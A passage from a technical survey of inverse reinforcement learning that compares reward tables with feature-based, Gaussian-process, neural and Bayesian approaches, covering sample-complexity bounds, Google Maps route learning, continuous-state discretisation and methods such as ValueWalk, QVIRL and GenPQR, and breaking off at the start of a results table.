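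In the three-state corridor, "always right" is not optimal under (1, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 0), so neither table is in the feasible set. Under (1, 0, 1), the expert loses 0.9 if it starts in s1 and nothing otherwise, so $C$ is 0.3 when the starting states are equally likely. Under (1, 0, 0), $C$ is 8.7. Kim and colleagues later put a limit on $C$ when they allowed each demonstrator a tolerance.

The algorithm for this approach, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the demonstrations. Given a candidate reward, it then estimates $J^*$ by planning with the exploration data and $J^E$ by averaging the candidate's total reward over the demonstrations. If the difference is below the threshold, it accepts the candidate. The table shows how much data is enough to estimate $C$ within $\varepsilon$ for every candidate at once, up to constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of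 steps in an episode and $k$ is the number of actions.

| Setting | Expert demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP, any reward | $H^3Nk/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3N^2k/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Finite MDP, reward linear in $d$ features | $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3N^2k/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDP | $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

For finite MDPs with unrestricted rewards, Lazzati and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the exploration figure up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The bound is on the number of episodes needed to learn unknown transition probabilities. It does not cover the number of demonstrations needed, and an observer who already knows the transitions, as in the corridor, needs no exploration.

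In the first row, the number of demonstrations still grows with $N$, so compatibility alone doesn't make large tables learnable from few demonstrations. The number grows because the observer needs a good estimate for every possible table at once. To check one table chosen in advance, the observer only has to estimate one average. If episodes have 10 steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees an error of at most 0.5 with 95% confidence from about 3,000 demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

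But CATY-IRL only checks tables, and finding one is much harder. The threshold also means little unless the rewards have a fixed scale. The table (0.01, 0, 0) favors the wrong action in every state, but its $C$ is only 0.087, so by this measure it fits better than (1, 0, 1). Any constant table also fits perfectly. The 2024 paper offers a multiplicative version of the measure as an alternative, but reports no experiments with either version.

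The 2025 extension covers experts who make mistakes. The observer specifies a range for the expert's loss, and a reward's non-compatibility is the distance between that range and the loss the reward implies. A range that excludes zero rules out constant tables, because no policy loses anything under them. Lazzati and colleagues also give an algorithm for finite MDPs, but not for linear ones, when the observer has a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. The amount of data needed in this case depends on how thoroughly the recordings cover the environment.

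### Faster rates for rewards built from features

Earlier bounds on how poorly a recovered reward explains the expert shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves this rate to $1/n$, so four times as many demonstrations reduce the bound to a quarter instead of a half.

They assume episodes of fixed length and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Their model of the expert includes a bonus for random choices, and they assume that any change in the weights changes the behaviour the model predicts. The real expert doesn't have to follow the model exactly, the demonstrations don't have to cover every state, and the state space can even be continuous.

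Two quantities fall at the new rate. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the recovered distributions over trajectories, minus the smallest divergence the features allow. The second is the squared error in the weights, so halving the error itself still takes four times as many demonstrations. When actions have deterministic effects and the model is correct, the squared error is proportional to $d/n$, and a lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

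A table has about as many features as states, so going from 64 regions to 16,384 separate cells requires about 256 times as many demonstrations for the same bound. A full table also violates the assumption that every change in the weights matters, since adding a constant to all entries has no effect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that their analysis still works if one treats indistinguishable rewards as the same.

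Their error measure gives more weight to changes that affect behaviour more. The total error can be small even when the entry for a state that the expert rarely reaches is far from the truth, so the fast rate doesn't contradict the 50-state corridor example.

### Matrices, constraints and planning

With 16,384 states, the transition matrix for each action has about 268 million entries, or 2.1 GB at eight bytes per entry. Solving one set of Bellman equations by Gaussian elimination takes about 3 trillion arithmetic operations. A current computer can do this, but doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of states by 4, the memory by 16 and the operations by 64.

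Most of these entries are zeros. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, an action can lead to at most four cells, so each matrix has at most 65,536 non-zero entries. Storing them with their positions takes less than 1 MB per matrix. Updating the value of every action in every state once then takes about 262,000 multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

Inverting a sparse matrix usually destroys this advantage. Each entry of $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in one state after starting in another, so it is positive whenever the agent can get from the second state to the first. On the grid, the agent can reach every state from every other, so all 268 million entries are non-zero. Ng and Russell's linear program contains this inverse. The program has one optimality constraint per state and alternative action, 49,152 in total, and each can involve all 16,384 rewards.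 Storing the coefficients alone would take 6.4 GB.

The program doesn't need the inverse, though. We can make the expert's values $V$ the unknowns and write the rewards in terms of them:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)V \ge 0, \qquad R = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})V.$$

In the three-state corridor, the constraints become V1 ≤ V2, V1 ≤ V3 and V2 ≤ V3, and the reward table is (V1 − 0.9 × V2, V2 − 0.9 × V3, 0.1 × V3). On the grid, each of the 49,152 constraints now involves at most four cells, so there are fewer than 200,000 coefficients and memory is no longer a problem, though the solver must still satisfy every constraint.

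Repeated planning is harder to avoid. Most IRL algorithms try a reward, plan with it, compare the result with the demonstrations and adjust the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeated updates take about 690 rounds to reduce the error in the values a thousandfold. On the sparse grid, that is about 180 million multiplications, which take well under a second, so a few hundred plans are practical. But the bound on PolicyWalk's running time grows with $N^2$, which is about 268 million for this grid. That many plans at a tenth of a second each would take ten months, although starting each plan from the previous one makes most of them faster to compute.

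Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when transitions are random, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations is not a convex problem in general, so a search can get stuck short of the best solution. Their formulation stays convex but may need more data. They leave open whether any algorithm for their model of the expert can both run fast and use as little data as possible, even for small finite problems.

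The reward table is not the main cause of these problems. Planning on the grid takes about as long with 64 shared weights as with 16,384 separate ones, because the planner still has to compute a value for every cell. A reward table can also take less space than stored policies. Barnes and colleagues point out that a traveller's policy depends on the destination, while the reward stays the same except at the destination itself. On the grid, a table of rewards for every state and action has 65,536 entries, while a table of policies for every possible destination has more than a billion.

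### States that are not in the table

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun consider directly choosing each state's reward to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. They object that such a reward probably has no meaningful structure and "would not be portable to novel state spaces".

This objection holds only when the states are new. If the states stay the same but the effects of actions change, a state table can transfer very well, as it did in Fu and colleagues' 16-state experiment. But if someone adds a state s4 at the right end of the corridor, the table (0, 0, 1) has no entry for it. Setting the missing entry to zero is a guess, and it would keep the agent near s3.

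Features do give an answer, but it depends on which features one chooses. If the feature is "next to the right-hand wall", the reward moves to s4. If it is the distance from the left-hand wall, s4 has a higher reward than s3. The demonstrations in the old corridor fit both, so they can't show which is right. Features let a reward carry over to a new corridor by adding an assumption about what the expert cares about, and if that assumption is wrong, the error carries over too.

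Levine and colleagues tested transfer on 32 × 32 grids with coloured objects in random places. The reward was positive in cells close to objects of both of two particular colours, negative in cells close to only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. The features were distances to the nearest object of each colour. Each method learned on one grid and then planned on four new grids with the objects rearranged.

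With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, their method found rewards that worked as well as the true one, including on the new grids. Sixteen such demonstrations can visit at most 128 of the 1,024 cells. Methods that used a weighted sum of the same features did worse, because the reward depends on a combination of distances that a sum can't express. Their experiments didn't include a table, but one would fail on the new grids because its entries, though still available for the same coordinates, would reflect the objects' old positions.

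### 360 million parameters in Google Maps

The largest example of something like a reward table has 360 million separate parameters, which Barnes and colleagues fitted for Google Maps. Each state is a road segment, and each parameter belongs to a move from one segment to the next, so this is a table over state-action pairs.

The parameters start at zero and adjust a baseline that Google's engineers had tuned by hand, which combines the predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A small penalty on absolute values, with a weight of $10^{-7}$, pulls each parameter back towards zero. A move that no driver makes in the data therefore still gets a sensible reward from the baseline.

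The table gives the share of journeys in the nine test areas for which each reward predicted the exact route, using the researchers' best planning method for the learned rewards:

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate parameters | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Both together | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Adding the separate parameters for individual roads to the neural network raised its accuracy by 4.0 percentage points for cars and 5.6 for two-wheelers. Adding the network to the separate parameters raised accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.6 points, so the parameters already captured most of what the network learned from the features. The project's headline improvements of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers are relative to the hand-tuned baseline, and the separate parameters account for only part of them.

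The overlap between predicted and actual car routes rose much less, from 69.6% with the network to 70.9% with both. Many of the gains were probably near misses that became exact matches.

So many parameters could be learned because there was a large amount of data. The 110 million training journeys averaged 99.5 segments by car and 47.4 by two-wheeler. That is between 5 and 11 billion observed moves, or roughly 15 to 30 per parameter, although busy roads have far more than quiet ones. Few other applications of IRL have nearly this much data.

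Especially large parameters tended to indicate errors in the map, as with the never-closed gate in Nottingham. In Spokane, Barnes and colleagues found that the model had learned a large negative reward for a stretch that the map marked as drivable although posts blocked it. That reward reflects drivers' inability to use the stretch rather than a preference to avoid it.

A dense matrix for 200 million states would take about 320 petabytes, so the researchers had to use the sparsity of the road network. In one city, a standard sparse format was 50 times slower than storing a list of exits for each road segment, with blanks added to make the lists equally long. Solving the equations directly was faster than iterating only for networks of up to about 10,000 states.

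Each region of the world had its own reward, trained separately. Simplifying the road network, mostly by merging segments with only one exit into the next segment, made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy. The planning method also saves time by modelling the driver's choices as random for the first few moves and assuming the best route after that. With ten random moves, it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and predicted routes slightly better. Training the final worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, though the work was spread over many.

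The separate parameters cannot be transferred to a new region, because each belongs to one particular move. This is partly why Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, rejected training in a small area and using the result worldwide. They also noted that preferences vary with local geography, and feature-based rewards trained in one region predicted routes less well in others.

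### When the state is a text

Google's approach works because millions of drivers use the same roads. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat this as a decision process, the state is the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible ten-token texts. A million demonstrations of that length would contain at most ten million different states, or about one in every $10^{40}$ possible states.

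The transitions are simple, since adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text. But paths that separate never meet again. Two texts that differ in their first token share no later state, even if every other token is the same, so a table would need separate entries for a sentence with a comma and the same sentence without it. Two drivers, by contrast, can take different streets to the same bridge and both provide evidence about it.

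A reward for text therefore has to be a function that can give similar values to similar texts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention representations from a pretrained model as possible features. Their bounds then depend on the number of features instead of the number of texts, and are tightest when transitions are deterministic, as they are for text. Kim and colleagues also use function approximation when they extend their feasible-set method from a grid to fine-tuning a language model.

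## Continuous states: discretisation and what replaces the table

Positions, speeds and joint angles can take any value in a range, so they cannot all be listed even in principle, unlike the roughly $10^{47}$ ten-token texts.

Suppose the corridor is three metres long and the state is the agent's exact position. There is always another position between any two, so a reward table could never be complete. A single entry would also have no effect on an agent that walks past, because the agent spends no time at any exact point. Demonstrations of any length leave almost every position unobserved. The observer therefore has to assume something about how nearby positions are related, and methods for continuous states differ mainly in what they assume.

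### Cutting the space into cells

Discretisation cuts the space into finitely many cells and treats each one as a state. Cells one metre wide turn the corridor back into the states s1, s2 and s3, and every method for tables then applies. This assumes that the reward is the same everywhere in a cell.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of continuous variables:

| Continuous variables | 50 cells per variable | 100 cells per variable |
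|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 100 million |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 1 trillion |

Even six continuous variables can make the table very large. In Lunar Lander, a standard simulated test, a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its state consists of two coordinates, two velocities, an angle and a rate of rotation, plus two yes-or-no entries for whether each leg touches the ground. Dividing each continuous variable into 50 cells gives 62.5 billion states, and a recording of 1,000 steps visits at most 1,000 of them.

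Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. With $d_s$ continuous state variables and $d_c$ continuous action variables, the number of operations needed to compute values to within an error $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{2d_s+d_c}$. With six state variables and one action variable, halving the error multiplies this bound by 8,192. The bound applies to planning, which most IRL methods do repeatedly. It may not apply to problems with special structure, such as a finite set of actions.

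Discretisation can work well in two dimensions. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides a continuous grid world into 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 30 × 30 cells. As the cells got smaller, the average error per cell fell from 0.156 to 0.096 to 0.080 with the least noise, and from 0.157 to 0.138 to 0.107 with the most. These figures leave out the discretisation error, because they compare each recovered table with the true reward divided into the same cells.

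Cells can vary in size and shape. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the positions of a robot arm with seven joint angles using a mixture of 40 Gaussian distributions, and treats each distribution as one state. Dividing each angle into 50 cells would have given about 781 billion states. The arm had to hold a spoon level so that a ball wouldn't fall out, which helped by ruling out most combinations of angles. An arm that could move freely would probably need many more states.

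### What happens inside a cell

Suppose the agent moves 0.4 metres per step and the cells are one metre wide. If the agent is equally likely to be anywhere in s2, a step to the right takes it into s3 with probability 0.4. A table model with this probability gives an agent that has just entered s2 from s1 a 40% chance of leaving at the next step, and a 13% chance of still being there after four steps. Neither can happen, because the agent enters s2 within the first 0.4 metres and so always needs two or three steps to leave. Its next cell depends on how long it has been in s2, which breaks the Markov property that the Bellman equations rely on.

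*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) warns that a path in the table model may be impossible in reality. For example, the model allows the agent to go from s1 to s2 to s3 in consecutive steps, but two steps cover only 0.8 metres and s2 is a metre wide. A real path may also be impossible in the model. If the observer works out each transition from the middle of the cell, a step right from 1.5 metres ends at 1.9 metres, still in s2. The agent in the model then never leaves s2, so the model cannot reproduce an expert's recorded walk to s3. The observer therefore has to choose the time step and the cell size together.

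Merging positions can also hide what the expert wants. An expert heading for a socket at 1.5 metres moves right from 1.1 metres and left from 1.9 metres. Both positions are in s2, so the expert appears indifferent between the two directions. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but they don't help if the state leaves out something important. A pendulum hanging straight down may be at rest or swinging fast, and dividing its angle more finely doesn't separate the two cases.

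Cell size also affects how much reward the agent collects. Suppose the goal is a single cell with a reward of 1 per second, and the agent walks through it at one metre per second. If the cell is a metre wide, the agent earns 1. If the corridor is divided into 30 cells, each 10 centimetres wide, it earns 0.1, and with 3,000 cells, each a millimetre wide, it earns 0.001. To keep the total the same, the observer has to multiply the reward by 10 for the 30-cell grid and by 1,000 for the 3,000-cell grid, or keep the goal a metre wide and let it cover several cells.

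Shorter time steps need a similar correction. *Discretizing Dynamics* multiplies the reward by the length of the step. The discount factor must also change, from 0.9 per second to $0.9^{0.1}$, or about 0.99, per tenth of a second. With both corrections, staying at the goal is worth 9.5, close to the 10 in the original corridor. Correcting only the discount factor would give 95, and correcting only the reward would give 1.

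For a softmax expert, $\alpha$ has to change as well. In the original corridor, moving right in s2 is worth 1.71 more than moving left. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the difference a metre from the goal is only 0.18, because the agent can quickly undo a wrong step. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of moving right drops from 0.85 to 0.54, so the same $\alpha$ describes a much less reliable expert.

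### Features and sampled constraints

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already includes a method for infinite state spaces. It replaces the table with a sum of features, each with a weight $w_i$. The expert's value function is then the same weighted sum of functions $V_i$, where $V_i$ is the value the expert's policy would have if feature $i$ were the whole reward. The policy is optimal if

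$$\sum_i w_i\Big(\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')\mid s,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')\mid s,a]\Big)\;\ge\;0$$

in every state $s$ and for every action $a$ other than the expert's action $a_1$.

The program has only as many unknowns as features but infinitely many constraints, so Ng and Russell check the constraints at a finite sample of states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two further changes from the finite-state program. Penalties replace the strict constraints, because there may be no weighted sum of the features under which the expert is optimal everywhere, and a limit on the weights replaces the limit on the rewards.

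One test of this approach is a continuous version of the 5 × 5 grid, a square with sides of length 1. The agent moves 0.2 at a time, with some noise, and the reward is 1 in a 0.2 × 0.2 corner and 0 elsewhere. Smooth bumps work reasonably well as features here, although they can't reproduce the sharp edge of the rewarded region. But covering the space with bumps brings back the curse of dimensionality, since ten per variable makes 100 bumps in two dimensions and a million in six.

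The sampled constraints also leave open whether the expert is optimal in the other states. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, address this with the "scenario approach", which limits how many unsampled constraints a solution is likely to violate. A standard bound of this kind says that

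$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+k\Big)$$

random constraints are enough for $k$ unknown weights, if one wants to be $1-\delta$ certain that the solution violates at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all constraints. For ten weights, a share of 1% and 95% certainty, this is about 2,600 constraints, however many dimensions the state has. The remaining 1% could still include the states that matter most. Kamoutsi and colleagues also allow continuous actions, and they add a normalisation to exclude trivial solutions.

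### An orthonormal basis with a guarantee

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, prove that their method finds a correct reward under certain conditions. They start with a single state variable between −1 and 1 and use an orthonormal basis, a fixed sequence of functions $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ such as suitably scaled sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. "Orthonormal" means that the product of two different functions integrates to 0 and the square of each function integrates to 1. They write both the reward and the transition probabilities in this basis:

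$$R(s)=\sum_j \alpha_j\phi_j(s), \qquad P_a(s'\mid s)=\sum_{i,j}\phi_i(s')\,Z^{(a)}_{ij}\,\phi_j(s).$$

The unknowns are the coefficients $\alpha_j$. The method keeps only the first $k$ functions and has four steps:

1. For each action, pick $n$ states at random and observe one transition from each. Average the products $\phi_i(s')\phi_j(s)$ and double the result, because the interval has length 2. This gives an estimate of each $Z_{ij}$.
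2. Combine the estimates into $F^{(a)}=\sum_r \gamma^r (Z^{(a_1)})^r(Z^{(a_1)}-Z^{(a)})$, which corresponds to the matrix in Ng and Russell's optimality condition.
3. Choose checkpoints so that no state is further than a distance $c$ from one of them.
4. Find the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values for which $\alpha^\top F^{(a)}\phi(s)\ge 1$ at every checkpoint and for every other action.

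The last step is to solve Komanduru and Honorio's program with coefficients in place of table entries. The program needs only finitely many checkpoints because the margin can't change abruptly. Suppose that, when the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1, the margin changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance, and some reward has a margin of at least $\beta$ everywhere. If $\beta$ is greater than $c\rho$ and there is enough data, then with high probability the program returns a reward that makes the expert's policy strictly optimal in every state. The amount of data needed grows with $k^2\log k$, as in the finite case.

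This guarantee relies on smooth dynamics. For a basis of sine and cosine waves, the proof requires a limit on how sharply the transition probabilities vary with both the current and the next state. A movement of exactly 0.4 metres every time breaks this limit, so the agent's movements must include some noise. The reward doesn't have to be smooth, because random transitions average out any part of it that the basis can't express. So if some reward makes the policy optimal, a reward in the basis does too.

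But one of the conditions excludes many ordinary problems. The absolute values in each row of $Z$ may sum to at most $\Delta$, which must be below $1/(2\gamma)$. If an orthonormal basis includes a constant function, the row for that function has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, because the probabilities of all next states add up to 1. $\Delta$ is therefore at least 1, and the theorem applies only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.5. One of the paper's experiments violates this condition, with a discount factor of 0.7 and a $\Delta$ of 1.45. The method's success rate there still improved with more samples as the theorem predicts, so the condition may be a limitation of the proof rather than of the method.

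The number of checkpoints grows exponentially with the number of state variables, $d$. Dexter and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable in general, since finite state spaces have the same problem. They avoid it by adding an assumption that the state splits into small groups of variables that change independently. One can then solve a separate problem for each group and add up the rewards. Lunar Lander doesn't fit this assumption, because the direction of the main engine's thrust depends on the craft's angle.

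### Gaussian processes and neural networks

Levine, Popović and Koltun's method, which did well on the grids of coloured objects, models the reward as a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions, under which the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel determines the covariance between the rewards of two states with features $x$ and $y$:

$$k(x,y)=\sigma^2\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-y_j)^2\Big).$$

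The weight $\lambda_j$ expresses how much feature $j$ matters, and the method learns these weights from the demonstrations.

If position in metres is the only feature in the corridor, and $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the rewards of positions one metre apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those two metres apart 0.14. If the prior mean is zero and the observer knows only that the reward at one end is 1, the best estimates of the rewards one and two metres from that end are also 0.61 and 0.14. As $\lambda$ grows, the correlations approach zero and the prior approaches Ramachandran and Amir's Gaussian prior on tables, in which each state has its own independent reward.

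The observer must now assume that the reward varies smoothly with the features. Under this assumption, a narrow puddle with a large penalty right in front of the goal is very improbable. Levine and colleagues also offer a "warped" kernel that allows sudden changes in reward around particular feature values, but this kernel makes the search more likely to get stuck, so they restart the search several times.

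Calculating with the kernel takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Levine and colleagues therefore fit the rewards at a smaller set of "inducing points", which are the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones, and use the kernel to fill in the rest. The number of points needed depends on how complicated the reward is; two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. The method removes the table of rewards, but it still needs a table of values covering every state in a finite MDP.

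Levine and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated three-lane highway, where the driver goes as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic near police vehicles. When the features took only discrete values, their method did slightly better than earlier ones on the training highway and much better on new highways. The earlier methods had fitted the behaviour reasonably well with the wrong features. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tests that are hard for weighted sums of features, and they expect the methods to perform similarly when good features are already known.

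*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses neural networks, which compute the reward through layers of adjustable weights. Training can start as it does for a table, by comparing how often the demonstrators visit each state with how often the model predicts they will. In a table, each difference would correct one entry, but in a network the differences adjust shared weights, so a correction in one state also changes the rewards of other states. The Gradient mentions fully convolutional networks, which can process a whole map like a picture.

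A neural network doesn't require a choice of kernel, but its assumptions about unseen states are harder to identify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that networks break the curse of dimensionality because they can approximate the value function with a small number of weights. This can't be true of every problem, since Chow and Tsitsiklis's bound applies to any algorithm. It may well be true of problems with enough regularity, but finding the right weights still requires non-convex optimisation.

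### Sampling values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk, the Bayesian method from 2007, proposes a reward table and must then solve a planning problem to measure how well the table explains the behaviour. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, which instead proposes Q-values and calculates the rewards from them.

Computing rewards from Q-values takes only a subtraction, but computing Q-values from rewards requires planning, because the maximum in the Bellman equation depends on the unknown Q-values.

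When rewards depend only on the state, ValueWalk can sample state values instead. In the corridor, the values (8.1, 9, 10) correspond to the table (0, 0, 1). Suppose the algorithm proposes raising the last value to 10.5. Each reward is the state's own value minus 0.9 times the best value it can reach in one step:

- s1: 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0
- s2: 9 − 0.9 × 10.5 = −0.45
- s3: 10.5 − 0.9 × 10.5 = 1.05

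The algorithm evaluates the prior at the table (0, −0.45, 1.05) and calculates the likelihood from the values, which requires no planning. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of the two observed moves, right in s2 and right in s3, rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Evenly spread Q-values don't correspond to evenly spread rewards, so the algorithm multiplies the prior by a determinant to correct for this. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference to the samples. They also sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant points that are still probable.

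They compared three samplers on small grids. The times are in seconds per effective sample, which allows for the fact that successive samples resemble each other:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of about 13, and working with Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24.

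On the 3 × 3 grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk. The expert walks to a square with a reward of 10, where the episode ends. The posterior also allows a mildly negative reward in that square if other squares have negative rewards too, because the expert might be ending the episode to escape them. A single recovered table would not show this possibility.

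In a continuous space, the Q-values can't be listed either, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that computes them. It evaluates the prior at a finite set of states and actions. It estimates the average value of the next state from simulated transitions or, if only recordings are available, from the single recorded next state.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on Lunar Lander and two simulated pendulum tasks. ValueWalk came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, and needed fewer demonstrations to do so than AVRIL, an earlier Bayesian method by Chan and van der Schaar. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

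### Fitting a distribution to the Q-values

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues introduced a faster method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL). Variational inference searches a chosen family of distributions for the one that best approximates the posterior, instead of running a long random walk. QVIRL uses Gaussian distributions over Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers. A kernel applied to two of these lists gives the correlation between their Q-values.

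The correlations matter because adding the same amount to all Q-values doesn't change the expert's choices. The observer may therefore know the differences between Q-values precisely but their overall level only roughly. In s3 of the corridor, the reward is V(s3) − 0.9 × V(s3). If V(s3) has a standard deviation of 10, the reward has a standard deviation of 1. A method that treated the two terms as independent would give a standard deviation of about 13.

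QVIRL needs three approximations:

- **The best next action.** The maximum of several Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method published by Clark in 1961, which takes the maximum of two quantities at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. Suppose two actions have independent Q-values with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. The larger of the two is 9.56 on average. A simpler approximation uses only the action with the highest mean, which here would give 9 and overestimate the reward of the previous state by about 0.5.
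- **The expert's choices.** There is no exact formula for the softmax probability when the Q-values are uncertain, so QVIRL reduces the gap between two actions according to the uncertainty. If moving right in s2 is worth 1.71 more on average, but this gap has a standard deviation of 2, the probability of moving right drops from 0.85 to about 0.76.
- **The comparison with the prior.** In a continuous space, QVIRL compares the recovered rewards with the prior only at sampled states. These should include states outside the demonstrations, such as ones the learner visits while trying out its own policy. Someone also has to choose how much this comparison counts relative to the fit to the expert's choices.

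In Lunar Lander and a simulated highway, QVIRL reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up when they had 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 on the highway.

The researchers also trained QVIRL on two Atari games, using only the pixels on the screen. Each state consists of four successive frames of 84 × 84 pixels, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible states has about 68,000 digits. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations:

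| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn, which learns a single Q-function | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, and it gave the expert's actions in new recordings a much higher probability than the other methods did. But the experiment measured only scores and predicted actions, so it doesn't show whether the recovered rewards are accurate. In Pong, copying the expert's actions works nearly as well as QVIRL.

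The prior for these games also took a lot of manual design. For Pong, 45% of the weight in the image kernel goes to whether small patches of the screen look alike, and another 45% to whether they change alike from frame to frame. In Atari, this kernel encodes the assumption that nearby states have similar rewards.

### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers a reward without searching for an optimal policy. It assumes a softmax expert whose values include a bonus for keeping choices random. The method, GenPQR, has three steps:

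1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, which gives the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$.
2. Use repeated regression to find the function $Q$ that satisfies
$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{b}\mu(b\mid s')\,Q(s',b)\Big].$$
3. Calculate the reward as $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)+g(s)$.

The observer normalises the reward by choosing $\mu$ and $g$ in advance, which fixes the average reward in each state, under the action probabilities $\mu$, at $g(s)$. A common choice is to assume that doing nothing has zero reward. The second step only evaluates the fixed policy $\mu$, so the equation contains no maximum.

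The choice of normalisation can greatly change the inferred rewards. The softmax expert favours right over left by odds of 2 to 1 in s1, 6 to 1 in s2 and 3 to 1 in s3. If the observer assumes that moving left always has a reward of zero, GenPQR gives rewards of −0.07, 0.85 and 0.92 for moving right in the three states. The assumption that rewards depend only on the state led to the table (0, −0.08, 1.01) instead, and both sets of rewards explain the expert's choices exactly.

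The state table and the GenPQR reward lead to different behaviour if someone swaps the effects of the two actions. An agent that plans with the state table still goes to s3 and stays there, while one that plans with the GenPQR reward leaves s3 and ends up moving back and forth between s1 and s2.

According to the paper, the normalisation is unnecessary for comparing policies in the original environment. Using $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ itself as the reward gives the same differences in value between policies. The normalisation matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward.

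In simulations with continuous states, GenPQR estimated the reward more accurately than its predecessor, DeepPQR, which learns its value function only from the moments when the expert takes one particular reference action. With 200 demonstrations and a rare reference action, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common reference action, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The true reward of the reference action was zero in these simulations, so the normalisation was correct by design.

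The method also needs an expert who takes every action at least occasionally. If the expert always moves right, the probability of moving left is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Even if every action has a positive probability, the error bound gets worse as the rarest action becomes rarer.

### Small grids as test cases

A table with a few dozen entries is small enough for ValueWalk to sample the posterior almost exactly. Researchers can then check a faster method by comparing its results with these samples.

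In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues did this for QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. They drew each square's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and used the same distribution as the prior. The observer saw five demonstrations of five steps each from a softmax expert with $\alpha = 2$.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
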